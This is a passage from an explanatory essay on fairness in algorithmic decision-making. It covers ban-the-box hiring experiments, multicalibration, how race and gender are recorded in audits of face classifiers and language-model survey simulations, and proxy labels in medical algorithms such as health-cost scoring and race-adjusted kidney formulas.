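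The second theorem suggests that hiding the record could backfire, because an employer who wants to avoid people with convictions then has a reason to guess from race. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested this by sending about 15,000 invented online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City, some before the laws took effect there in 2015 and some after. The applicants were all men of about 21 or 22 seeking entry-level jobs, mostly at chain shops and restaurants. Each employer got a matched pair of applications, one with a distinctly Black name and one with a distinctly white name. Agan and Starr randomly assigned felony convictions, year-long employment gaps, and GEDs (certificates earned instead of a high school diploma). Some employers had never asked about convictions. Agan and Starr subtracted any change at those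 employers to separate the effect of the laws from other changes over the same months, as *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), an earlier draft, explains.

J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary of the experiment, reports that employers who asked about criminal records on job applications called back 8.2% of applicants with a conviction and 13.4% of those without one. Before the laws took effect, the employers who would have to remove the question called back 10.7% of Black applicants and about 11.5% of white applicants, a gap that could easily have been due to chance. Afterwards, they called back 10.4% of Black applicants and about 14.8% of white applicants. The white advantage rose from 7% to 43% in relative terms. Callbacks rose most for white men with convictions and fell for Black men without them.

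This closely resembles the second theorem, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan's decision-maker uses true averages, whereas Agan and Starr think the employers overestimated how much more common convictions are among Black men. J-PAL adds that having a GED predicts a record much better than race does, yet callbacks did not depend on it. An employer relying on accurate statistics would have used the GED. The laws took away a fact about applicants, and employers seem to have replaced it with a false belief, which makes this a case of idealization as well as abstraction. Using race this way was also illegal, since federal law forbids employers to act on racial generalizations even when they are accurate.

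Studies of other hiring information have found similar results. EconoFact, a site where economists summarise research, reports that bans on credit checks reduced job-finding among Black job-seekers by 7–16%, and that letting employers test for drugs raised employment among low-skilled Black men by 7–30%.

The evidence on employment is much less clear. The economists Doleac and Hansen found that ban-the-box laws reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by about 5%. Burton and Wasser's *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025) corrects mistakes in how the earlier work recorded the laws. The drop remains in the survey Doleac and Hansen used, but a much larger census survey shows no detectable effect. In *Ban-the-Box Laws* (2024), Kaestner and Wang studied a longer period, from 2004 to 2019, and found no reliable effect overall. In places with the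 laws, employment among young Black men without degrees fell by three or four percentage points in the years up to 2014 and rose by two points in later years. They suspect that weak enforcement is part of the reason. In Minneapolis–St Paul, 21% of businesses still asked about criminal records on their application forms in 2016.

The laws' benefits to people with records are uncertain too. Granik and Kulow, who support the laws, cite one study that found a gain of four percentage points in public employment for people with convictions and another that found almost no effect in Seattle. *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?* (Weiss, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) followed nearly 23,000 applications at a Texas medical school and hospital that voluntarily removed the box in 2014. People with records got no more conditional offers than before. Managers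 may have started to rely more on other traits associated with a record, but the study had no data on race and could not test whether race was one of them.

Agan and Starr's experiment is strong evidence that hiding a fact about applicants can lead employers to use race instead, at least when they choose whom to call back. Because it measured callbacks rather than hiring, it is only weak evidence that the laws have reduced Black men's employment overall. National surveys can't isolate the laws' effect well either, because they mix the employers who changed their forms with many who didn't.

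### Searching for badly scored groups

If the trouble comes from cells that mix different people, one remedy is to look within them for groups that the system treats badly. Checking a few broad groups is not enough. Suppose 50 young men, 50 young women, 50 older men and 50 older women apply to an employer, and its software recommends all the young men and older women for interviews and nobody else. It recommends half of each sex and half of each age group, but no young women or older men. The computer scientist Michael Kearns and his colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering". Subgroup fairness requires some measure, such as the false positive rate, to be roughly equal across a large collection of overlapping groups.

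Multicalibration applies the same idea to scores. A score is calibrated if, among people who get 0.45, about 45% turn out to have the outcome. It is multicalibrated if this holds within every group on a long list. For each group S and each score v,

|P(Y = 1 | S, score = v) − v| ≤ α,

where α is the error that the designers are willing to tolerate. The list might include every group that two or three features can define, such as people with a degree and a long gap.

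Ruth's cell illustrates the correction. Suppose that 10 of its 40 past hires had gaps because they had been nursing a relative, and that 8 of these 10 stayed the year, compared with 10 of the other 30. The score of 0.45 is right for the cell as a whole but much too low for the carers, whose rate is 0.8.

1. The algorithm compares scores with outcomes in each group on its list and finds that 80% of the carers scored at 0.45 stayed.
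2. It raises their score to 0.8.
3. It searches again. The people still at 0.45 are now the other 30, of whom only a third stayed, so it lowers their score to 0.33.
4. It goes on until no group has an error larger than α.

The search has to end. Each correction lowers the average squared difference between scores and outcomes by the share of people it affects times the square of the error. If the algorithm considers only sets containing at least 1% of people and tolerates errors of up to 0.1, each correction lowers that average by at least 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. The average starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below zero, so the algorithm can make at most 10,000 corrections.

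With a score of 0.8, Ruth would pass the vendor's threshold. But nobody recorded who the carers were, so the algorithm can't find them. The method can even do harm when the description leaves out too much. If the college in the essay example records group membership but not essays, a score of 7.25 is too low for A and too high for D. The algorithm will change it to 8 for A and 6.5 for D, and D will lose every place. These new scores are perfectly calibrated for both groups, but they cause the harm described in the second theorem.

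Engineers now have several ways to do this in practice. *MCGrad* (2025) is one for web-scale systems. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) finds that some ordinary models already have small errors across groups, but that a correction step generally reduces them further. Standard recalibration, which adjusts scores without regard to groups, is less dependable. In one test on US census data about laptop computers, *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) compares two common recalibration methods. One reduced a measure of error across groups from 0.047 to 0.032, and the other increased it to 0.406. The second method barely changed the model's ordinary error, from 0.079 to 0.082, so an engineer who looked only at that figure would have missed the increase in error across groups.

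### Small groups and private facts

Ten carers is a small sample. Even if nursing a relative made no difference and each carer had a 45% chance of staying, eight or more would stay about 3% of the time. An algorithm that searched a hundred groups of that size would, on average, find about three such results by chance, and it would adjust scores that were already accurate.

*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) confirms on artificial data that the error in estimating multicalibration shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many people. At pymetrics, where a position drew about 2,400 applications, a group making up 1% of applicants would have had 24 members, and only those hired would have had an outcome to check. The paper also explores whether weak labels, which give only partial or indirect information about the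 outcome, could replace clean ones. Weak labels could make data cheaper to collect, but they would not increase the number of people in a rare group.

Privacy is a reason to collect and publish less detail. To check its scores for carers, the insurer would have to ask every applicant about sick relatives, and a manager could then use the answers to reject people he expected to take time off. Publishing results for small groups can also reveal facts about individuals. If the insurer publishes the number who stayed in a group of ten, then publishes it again after one person joins the group, anyone who knows she joined can work out whether she stayed.

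Differential privacy is a standard protection against this. It adds random noise to published figures, so that one person's record makes little difference to what anyone can learn. At a common setting, the noise in a count is typically about 1.4 people. That hardly matters in a group of 1,000, but in a group of ten it shifts the share who stayed by about 0.14, more than the error of 0.1 that the algorithm was supposed to correct.

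## Categories of race, gender and other identities

Nobody in Ruth's cell knows they are in it, and the cell will disappear if the vendor adds the right feature. A category such as "woman", "Black" or "disabled" lasts much longer. People use its name for themselves and each other, it has a history, and it affects the lives of those in it whatever software an employer buys.

In *Sorting Things Out*, the standard study of classification systems, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star describe classifications as part of society's infrastructure. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, add that people rarely notice this infrastructure until it breaks down. Someone who fits the boxes on a form, for example, hardly thinks about them. Bowker and Star discuss apartheid South Africa, where officials decided each person's race, and with it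 where that person could live, and sometimes assigned members of one family to different races. Less drastic systems also reflect the concerns of whoever designs them. Ciston (2025) cites a study of European migrant databases, which found that countries recorded education and marital status in more or less detail depending on how they perceived the people arriving.

The philosopher Ian Hacking used the phrase "making up people" to describe how classifying people can change them. Unlike rocks, people may accept a classification, resist it or join with others who share it, and the category then has to describe people who have changed. Hanna and colleagues cite research suggesting that the race Americans report in surveys, which most analysts would treat as fixed, may also change with their circumstances. People who lose a job or go to prison may be more likely to "darken" the race they report,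 while those whose incomes rise may "lighten" it.

### Race as an attribute and race as a relation

Researchers who study fair algorithms usually record race as one value per person in a table, as they might record height. Hanna and colleagues object that this makes race look like a natural property of individuals. They see race as a relation between groups, one that institutions created and still maintain. A 1790 law, for instance, reserved American naturalization for "free white" persons, so courts had to decide who was white. Lawyers cited Iranians as evidence both for and against other people's claims to whiteness. Measuring the applicants more carefully would not have settled the argument, because it was about who would get a citizen's rights.

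If an audit finds that an employer's software rejects Black applicants at a higher rate than white ones, an auditor who thinks of race as an attribute may conclude that race causes the difference, and recommend adjusting the software until the rates match. An auditor who thinks of race as a relation would ask what schools, landlords and earlier employers did to produce the difference. Public health researchers have similarly moved from studying the effects of race to studying the effects of racism. Hanna and colleagues also cite a survey of crime-prediction software in 13 places. In 9 of them, the software used data that the police had produced while under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices, a problem that can be identified without recording race as a variable.

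In O'Neill's terms, the race column is an abstraction, since it leaves out the history without denying it. It is an idealization, however, to ask how a person's life would have gone if their race had been different and everything else the same. Race has usually affected where the person lived, which schools they attended and how strangers treated them, so everything else would not have been the same. The objection therefore seems stronger against some conclusions researchers draw from the column than against recording race.

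### One person, several races

A dataset's column for race can contain very different kinds of fact. Hanna and colleagues adapt a list from the sociologist Wendy Roth, which includes the race people name in their own words, the box they tick on a form, the race others take them for, the race they think others take them for, and physical features such as skin colour. The race others take someone for can change once they hear the person's name or accent.

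Daniel, a hypothetical job applicant, has a Black mother and a white father and calls himself Black. Recruiters who meet him assume he is white, and a clerk at his last employer recorded him as Hispanic, guessing from his surname. Real records also disagree. Roth cites health studies in which people's own answers about their race differ from their medical records or death certificates, and the sociologist Pamela Oliver found that the same person's recorded race can differ between records in a single jurisdiction. The best-known audit in the field, ProPublica's study of a risk score for defendants in Broward County, Florida, took race from the sheriff's records. One of its authors told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people.

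How an audit measures race can change its result. Imagine 200 applicants, half of whom call themselves Black and half white. Recruiters see 20 of the Black applicants as white. They recommend 35% of the people they see as Black and 50% of those they see as white. The official records list those 20 people as Black, but they wrongly list as white 20 other Black applicants whom the recruiters see as Black.

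| Measure of race | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What recruiters see | 28 of 80 (35%) | 60 of 120 (50%) | 0.70 |
| What applicants say | 38 of 100 (38%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.76 |
| Official records | 31 of 80 (39%) | 57 of 120 (47.5%) | 0.82 |

A common American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This employer fails on the first two measures and passes on the third, although the recruiters' decisions are the same in all three.

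The gap is largest for observed race because the recruiters acted on what they saw. If the disadvantage had come from family wealth or segregated schools, Daniel's appearance would have mattered less, and the race he reported might have been the better measure. Hanna and colleagues cite a comparison of five measures in which self-identified race, with five options, explained more of the inequality in income, housing and health than the other four.

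### Labels for photographs of people

Software that classifies photographs has to work from appearance alone. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures that researchers used for years to train and test such software, took its labels, including 2,832 for people, from a database of English words. Some of the labels for people were slurs, and others, such as "kleptomaniac", named things that no photograph can show. In 2019 ImageNet's own researchers announced that they would remove 1,593 of the labels for people as offensive or sensitive. Raters they recruited found only 158 of the remaining 1,239 easy to picture. Removing the insults was worthwhile, but it did not correct the false assumption that a photograph shows what kind of person someone is.

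Gender classification is a harder case, because people often do guess a stranger's gender correctly. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested products that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ were selling in 2017. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for their range of skin colours and their many women legislators. They did not label the portraits by race, since people who count as Black in the United States vary widely in skin colour and racial categories change from country to country. A dermatologist instead assigned each face to one of six skin types, which they grouped into lighter and darker. The products made these errors, in percent:

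| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces and at least 61% of each product's errors. Image quality doesn't seem to fully explain this result. The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, but South Africa's were sharp and consistently lit, and the only people Microsoft's product misclassified in those were darker-skinned women.

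The three companies improved quickly. *Actionable Auditing* repeated the test in August 2018 and found that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies missing from the first test did worse. Amazon's product misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*.

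The problem persists in some classifiers. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three, InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace, on faces made by two image generators. InsightFace and DeepFace were least accurate on Black women, at between 32.5% and 58.5%. FairFace classified women of every race correctly at least 95.5% of the time. These results suggest that large gaps are avoidable, though they do not show how today's commercial products perform on photographs.

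More accurate software still sorts everyone into two genders. Buolamwini and Gebru used the labels "male" and "female" because the products did, and assigned them from names, titles and appearance. They acknowledge that these labels leave out transgender identities, and that the companies did not explain whether they meant gender identity or biological sex. The audit therefore had to keep a crude category for gender, although it replaced the one for race with something finer. Because the labels relied partly on appearance, a woman whom strangers often take for a man could have been labeled male, and a classifier that made the same mistake would have been counted as correct.

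### Language models that imitate groups

Companies and researchers now use language models in place of survey respondents or test users, and often tell the models to answer as a member of some group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared such answers with those of 3,200 people across 16 identities, including races, genders, generations and disabilities. Some people answered as members of a group, while outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers collected 100 answers for each identity from each of four models available in mid-2023, including GPT-4, and measured whether the models' answers were more like those of members or outsiders.

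One question was what it is like to belong to the group. Six measures of similarity and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders than to those of members in 23 of the comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the training text, which rarely identifies its author. When a web page mentions a group by name, the writer may well be an outsider. They found no such effect in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

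The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure, which Wang and colleagues call flattening. When a question had five possible positions, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three. The models often wrote that being non-binary means having people ignore one's pronouns, while the human participants included someone who uses both "he" and "they". The researchers attribute the flattening to training, which rewards a model for producing the most likely text and so favours typical answers over unusual ones.

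They predicted that newer models would not easily escape these problems if companies kept training them the same way. Later tests support this, but also show that models exaggerate the differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared answers from four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with large surveys of Americans and of people in 63 countries. Americans' political leanings explain about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but in some simulated answers the figure was about 67%. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one. A company that used them to choose which group of Americans to target would have picked the wrong one about half the time.

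Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found both effects in GPT-6.1-Sol and two smaller models. Their groups were political parties, so the results may not carry over exactly to race or gender. The share of variation that a group explains is

B / (B + W),

where B is the variance between groups and W the variance within them. Suppose two equally large parties average 3.5 and 4.5 on a seven-point scale, and the standard deviation within each is 1.5. Then B is 0.5² = 0.25 and W is 1.5² = 2.25, so party explains 10% of the variation. In one survey, GPT-6.1-Sol made the gap between the parties 2.23 times as wide as it really was and the spread within them 0.41 times as large. With those changes, B becomes 1.24 and W becomes 0.38, and party explains 77%. The model has almost turned a category into a cell, in which everyone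 gets the same answer.

When a model invents people, it can also emphasize race over the other details it was given. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 756 self-descriptions by 126 Americans with 1,512 characters that three models wrote from matching profiles. The people mostly wrote about work, family and what they liked. The models kept using words such as "heritage", "resilience" and, for Hispanic characters, "abuela", even when the profile also gave an occupation and a relationship status.

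Simulated respondents can still be useful. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which models predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. Simulated averages for a whole population can be roughly right even when the estimates for groups within it are badly wrong, so they may be adequate when only the average matters, but a researcher who wants to know what blind people think of a new website should ask blind people.

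Attempts to restore the missing variety have had mixed results. When Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random, it began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. Replacing "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre often brought answers closer to those of Black participants, but a gap remained. Bang and colleagues found that randomness mostly makes each simulated person inconsistent. On one model, simulated people who answered twice were only 33–59% as consistent as real people questioned ten days apart. Their own method gives each simulated person lasting traits, such as how closely they follow politics and where they disagree with their party. This reproduced the pattern of real opinions better, but the method draws those traits at random, so it can make a simulated group more realistic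 without revealing anything new about its members.

### One template for every group

Researchers overlook differences between categories as well as within them. In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Wang (2025) criticizes fairness researchers for often defining a protected attribute A, "e.g., race or gender", and then developing a method without considering which attribute it is.

A prominent test of stereotyping in language models starts with 16 stereotypes from the research literature, such as that women should not be in science and engineering and that Asians are bad at driving. To produce more test sentences, its designers applied every stereotype to every group. The test therefore treats "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype, although the common stereotype of Asians is nearly the opposite. A model can score well by rejecting claims that hardly anyone makes, and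 the many meaningless sentences may hide how it handles real stereotypes.

Wang lists other differences that affect an audit:

- Age changes predictably and gender does not, so old records go out of date in different ways.
- American courts examine a government's use of race more strictly than its use of gender, so a correction that is lawful for one may be unlawful for the other.
- Many neighbourhoods are segregated by race and few by gender, so an address gives away much more about race.
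- Sorting Americans into only Black and white leaves out about 11% of them, while sorting them into only men and women leaves out 1–2%. Counting a multiracial person in two groups may be informative, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful.

Age groups can be arbitrary too. One popular test compares people over 60 with younger people, although the main American law on age discrimination in employment protects workers aged 40 and over. A model that treated 45-year-olds badly could still do well on this test.

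Wang asks only that researchers explain why a method designed for one category suits another, not that they develop a separate method for every group. A pay gap, for example, may mean much the same whoever earns less, and adding a column for disability to an existing audit can draw attention to people whom auditors have ignored. This seems a reasonable request and a small burden compared with the harm of publishing a misleading test.

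### Finding discrimination without fixing the categories

Despite these criticisms, institutions still have reason to record such categories, because without them nobody can tell whether a system treats a group badly. Microsoft's error rate was 6.3% overall but 20.8% for darker-skinned women, a gap that can't be seen in the overall figure. Hanna and colleagues accept the need for categories. They write that race is a social construction but still has power, and that research on inequality has to measure it. They and other critics disagree about how to do so.

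Hanna and colleagues propose collecting several measures of race where possible, and stating which one a study uses and why. This would have exposed the disagreement in the audit of 200 applicants. But collecting several measures costs more, requires asking people more personal questions, and lets an employer pick the measure that makes it look best, which in that example is the official record. Auditors can prevent such selective reporting by choosing the main measure before they see the results, based on how they think the harm occurs. If they suspect that recruiters judge by appearance, they should use observed race.

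Another approach is to design groups for each problem. Skin type suited a test of cameras and face classifiers, but it would not help show whether employers discriminate against applicants because of their names. Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes suggest using machine learning to find race-like groups in patterns of segregation, so that a system can address segregation without relying on official racial categories. Hanna and colleagues object that groups based on where people live may make little sense in a court or a school, and that people will read them as races anyway. They add that employers and police officers already sort people by race, and replacing the category in the data would not stop them. It could easily make their behaviour harder to detect.

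Wang's version of this approach keeps the familiar categories but uses only those relevant to the system. For a chatbot that teaches algebra, an auditor might check that it treats boys and girls alike, that its word problems suit pupils from different cultures, that it does not talk down to adult learners, and above all that it works for pupils of different abilities. Marital status could be left out. Using fewer categories also produces fewer small groups. But the selection depends on the auditor's judgment, and the auditor may easily miss people whom everyone else has overlooked.

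A third possibility is to keep official categories and revise them as people's circumstances and views of themselves change, which Hacking's argument suggests they will. The US census has done this repeatedly. Until 1960 its interviewers decided what race people were. After the 1950 census had badly undercounted non-white Americans, and as the civil rights movement grew, it began asking people to classify themselves. A federal directive of 1977 set five standard groups, and its 1997 revision let people choose more than one race. Each change accommodated people whom the old categories described badly, but made figures from different years harder to compare. If Daniel ticked "Black" in 1990 and both "Black" and "white" in 2000, an auditor studying the two decades would have to decide where to count him. Asking both the old and new questions for a few years would at least show how much that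 decision matters.

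## Proxies and the data they produce

The label in Ruth's case, staying twelve months, is a proxy. An institution measures a proxy in place of what it wants to know, and even perfectly accurate records of a proxy can mislead an institution that relies on them.

### From an idea to a number

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses measurement theory from the social sciences to explain how such mistakes happen. A construct is an idea that nobody can observe directly, such as health need, a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. To measure a construct, people have to choose things they can observe and make assumptions about how these relate to it. For example, researchers often use income as a proxy for socioeconomic status, which places a wealthy artist with a low income near the bottom.

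Even measuring height requires assumptions. For someone who uses a wheelchair, sitting height may matter more than standing height. Men and women both exaggerate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more. An analyst who treated these errors as random would overestimate the height difference between the sexes.

A measure should first be reliable, meaning that similar inputs give similar results. Britain's Universal Credit benefit system was not. It added up a claimant's wages over a month that began when the person applied, so someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month. Its developers could have found the fault by trying different starting dates. In New York, a formula that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores gave a teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the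 next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much.

Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures the construct in a meaningful and useful way. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, each of which amounts to a question:

- Face validity: do the results look plausible?
- Content validity: does the measure include everything that belongs to the construct, and nothing else?
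- Convergent validity: does it agree with measures that researchers have already validated?
- Discriminant validity: does it vary with something it should have little to do with?
- Predictive validity: does it predict related facts that did not go into it?
- Hypothesis validity: does it support well-founded hypotheses about the construct?
- Consequential validity: what happens when people use it?

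The validity of a measure is a matter of degree, and a good result on one test can be misleading. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, counts a defendant as reoffending if police arrest them again within two years. Arrest records include some innocent people and omit offenders who are never caught. COMPAS scores would probably agree with other scores based on arrests, but only because they share this fault. Testing the predictions on new defendants, as engineers normally do, would not reveal the fault either, because the new records also consist of arrests.

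### Health costs and health needs

Many American hospitals run programs that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because the programs are expensive, hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such software to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) draws on one widely used product's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with their medical and insurance records.

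The software's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and white patients with equal scores had about the same costs in the following year. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. An auditor who checked only whether the software predicted costs equally well for both groups would have approved it. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that led to automatic selection, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8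 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney disease.

This happened because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. All the patients had insurance, but some may have lacked transport or been unable to take time off work, and some may have distrusted doctors or received worse treatment from them. In an experiment that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers assigned them a Black doctor. A simple comparison of average costs would have hidden the lower spending, because Black patients had so many more illnesses that they cost more than white patients overall ($8,442 against $7,540).

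To estimate how much the proxy mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

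| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the Black share. The share stayed below the 46.5% in the simulation, which used patients' actual health in the following year, something no hospital could know in advance. The switch is also less useful to a hospital that mainly wants to save money, because the patients selected account for less of its spending. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs was reasonable, since cutting costs was one of the program's aims, but it was a mistake to treat the result as a measure of need.

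The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with costs cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers began working with the manufacturer, unpaid, on a better product. They also offered other organizations free help, according to *Research Insights*, published by the foundation that funded the study. The 84% reduction was calculated on past data and does not measure how many patients have since received extra care.

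Later research found a similar problem in how Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, calculates payments for groups of patients. According to *Risk Adjustment And Promoting Health Equity In Population-Based Payment* (2023), its formula overpredicts annual spending on Black and Hispanic patients by $376 to $1,264. The usual correction would lower payments to match actual spending, which is already lower than spending on comparable white patients. The paper therefore recommends setting payments above current spending for groups that have received too little.

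### Race in kidney formulas

The health-cost software was biased even though it ignored race. Other medical formulas use race explicitly, and in 2020 members of Congress asked for a federal review of them. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* covers this request.

The best known of these formulas estimates how fast the kidneys filter blood. Doctors can't easily measure this directly, so the formula uses the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, so a high level suggests they are failing. A formula published in 1999 raised the estimate for Black patients by 21%, and a later version raised it by about 16%. The designers reasoned that Black people have more muscle on average, and so would have more creatinine in their blood even when their kidneys worked equally well.

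The adjustment affected who could get a transplant. American doctors can generally refer a patient who is not yet on dialysis once the estimate falls below 20. Suppose that two patients, one Black and one white, have the same blood test, age and sex, and that the unadjusted estimate for both is 18. The white patient qualifies. The Black patient's estimate is

18 × 1.16 = 20.9,

so that patient has to wait until the disease gets worse.

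In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) call the claim about muscle a misconception without evidence. Critics also objected that race is a social category, and that delays were especially harmful to a group with high rates of kidney failure. Some specialists feared that removing race would put politics ahead of accuracy. Their concern was legitimate, because an estimate that is too low can also do harm, for example by leading a doctor to withhold a drug or reduce its dose.

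In 2021 a task force of the two main American kidney organizations recommended removing race from the formula used to estimate kidney function. The national transplant network required its centres to use a race-free formula from July 2022. In January 2023 it told them to find Black patients on their waiting lists whom the old formula had delayed and credit them for the lost time.

Obayemi and colleagues studied the results at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago. Of 274 Black patients who were candidates for extra waiting time, 109 received it. They gained a mean of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7, with a range of one month to 21 years. By July 2024, 27 of them had received a kidney. The study does not show how many of the 27 would have received one anyway. Because donated kidneys are scarce, moving some patients up a waiting list also moves others down. That does not make the correction unfair,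 because the old order depended on a formula that treated identical blood tests differently.

Another 104 patients got nothing because the centre could not find an old laboratory result that proved the delay. Some had probably been tested at other clinics, and others may not have seen a doctor until their kidneys failed. Obayemi and colleagues suggest assigning staff to help patients find old results. Without such help, the remedy for a bad measurement depends on incomplete records.

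The change of formula made little difference for most people. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the old and new formulas in 21,617 people in Amsterdam. The new one modestly increased the number of people of African ancestry who counted as having kidney disease, but the two formulas classified nearly everyone the same way. In *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*, a study of 300 Black patients, the change had minimal effect on the dosing of diabetes drugs and on who could take them. A change this small matters mainly to people close to a threshold, as transplant candidates often are.

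Better measurement may also make the argument about race less important. When researchers added a second blood marker, cystatin C, to the old formula, the adjustment for Black patients fell from 16% to 8%. This suggests that race was partly a proxy for something a blood test could detect. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* describes newer formulas that use creatinine, cystatin C or both, with no adjustment for race.

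### Using race to correct for poor records

Adjusting for race can sometimes help in medicine, despite the kidney case. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) found an example in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*. They predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black.

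A close relative with the cancer normally means a higher risk, but people can report only what they know. Black participants were less likely than white ones to report an affected relative (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%), although they developed the cancer slightly more often. A doctor should therefore find the absence of a recorded family history less reassuring for a Black patient than for a white one.

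Zink and colleagues built one model that ignored race and another that included it and let the importance of family history differ between Black and white participants. In the race-blind model, a reported family history multiplied everyone's odds of cancer by 1.26. In the other model, it multiplied the odds by 1.80 for white participants and by only 1.02 for Black participants. That model also gave Black participants with no reported family history 1.38 times the odds of similar white participants. The race-blind model underestimated risk for Black people and overestimated it for white people. Including race raised the Black share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%, so a clinic using the model to decide whom to screen would have screened more Black patients.

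The gain in accuracy was small. A standard measure of accuracy is the chance that a model ranks a random person who developed the cancer above a random one who did not, which is 50% for random guessing. Including race raised this chance from 60.6% to 61.3% overall.

Missing family histories probably explain only part of the difference between the groups. If a tenth of Black participants had an affected relative and half of those people did not report it, only about 5% of the participants without a reported history would have a hidden one. This would reduce a multiplier of 1.80 to about 1.73, still far above 1.02. Some of the reported histories may also have been wrong, or other differences between the groups may have mattered. Zink and colleagues checked several alternatives, including income and insurance, and still consider underreporting an important cause. The adjusted model makes better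 predictions whatever the cause, but a clinic would need to know what was wrong with its records to improve them.

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes the general disagreement over using race in prediction models. Opponents worry that doctors will judge individuals by group averages and mistake a social category for a biological one. Supporters worry that leaving race out will make predictions less accurate, especially for minorities. Neither worry settles every case. The kidney adjustment relied on a doubtful claim about bodies, while the cancer adjustment was based on a difference researchers had found in the records.

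The quality of the label also matters. A cancer diagnosis is a fairly good record of who has cancer, though it misses undiagnosed cases. Zink and colleagues warn that adjusting for race may not help if the label is biased. For instance, adding race to the health-cost software would have achieved little because the software already predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients.

### How police records can confirm themselves

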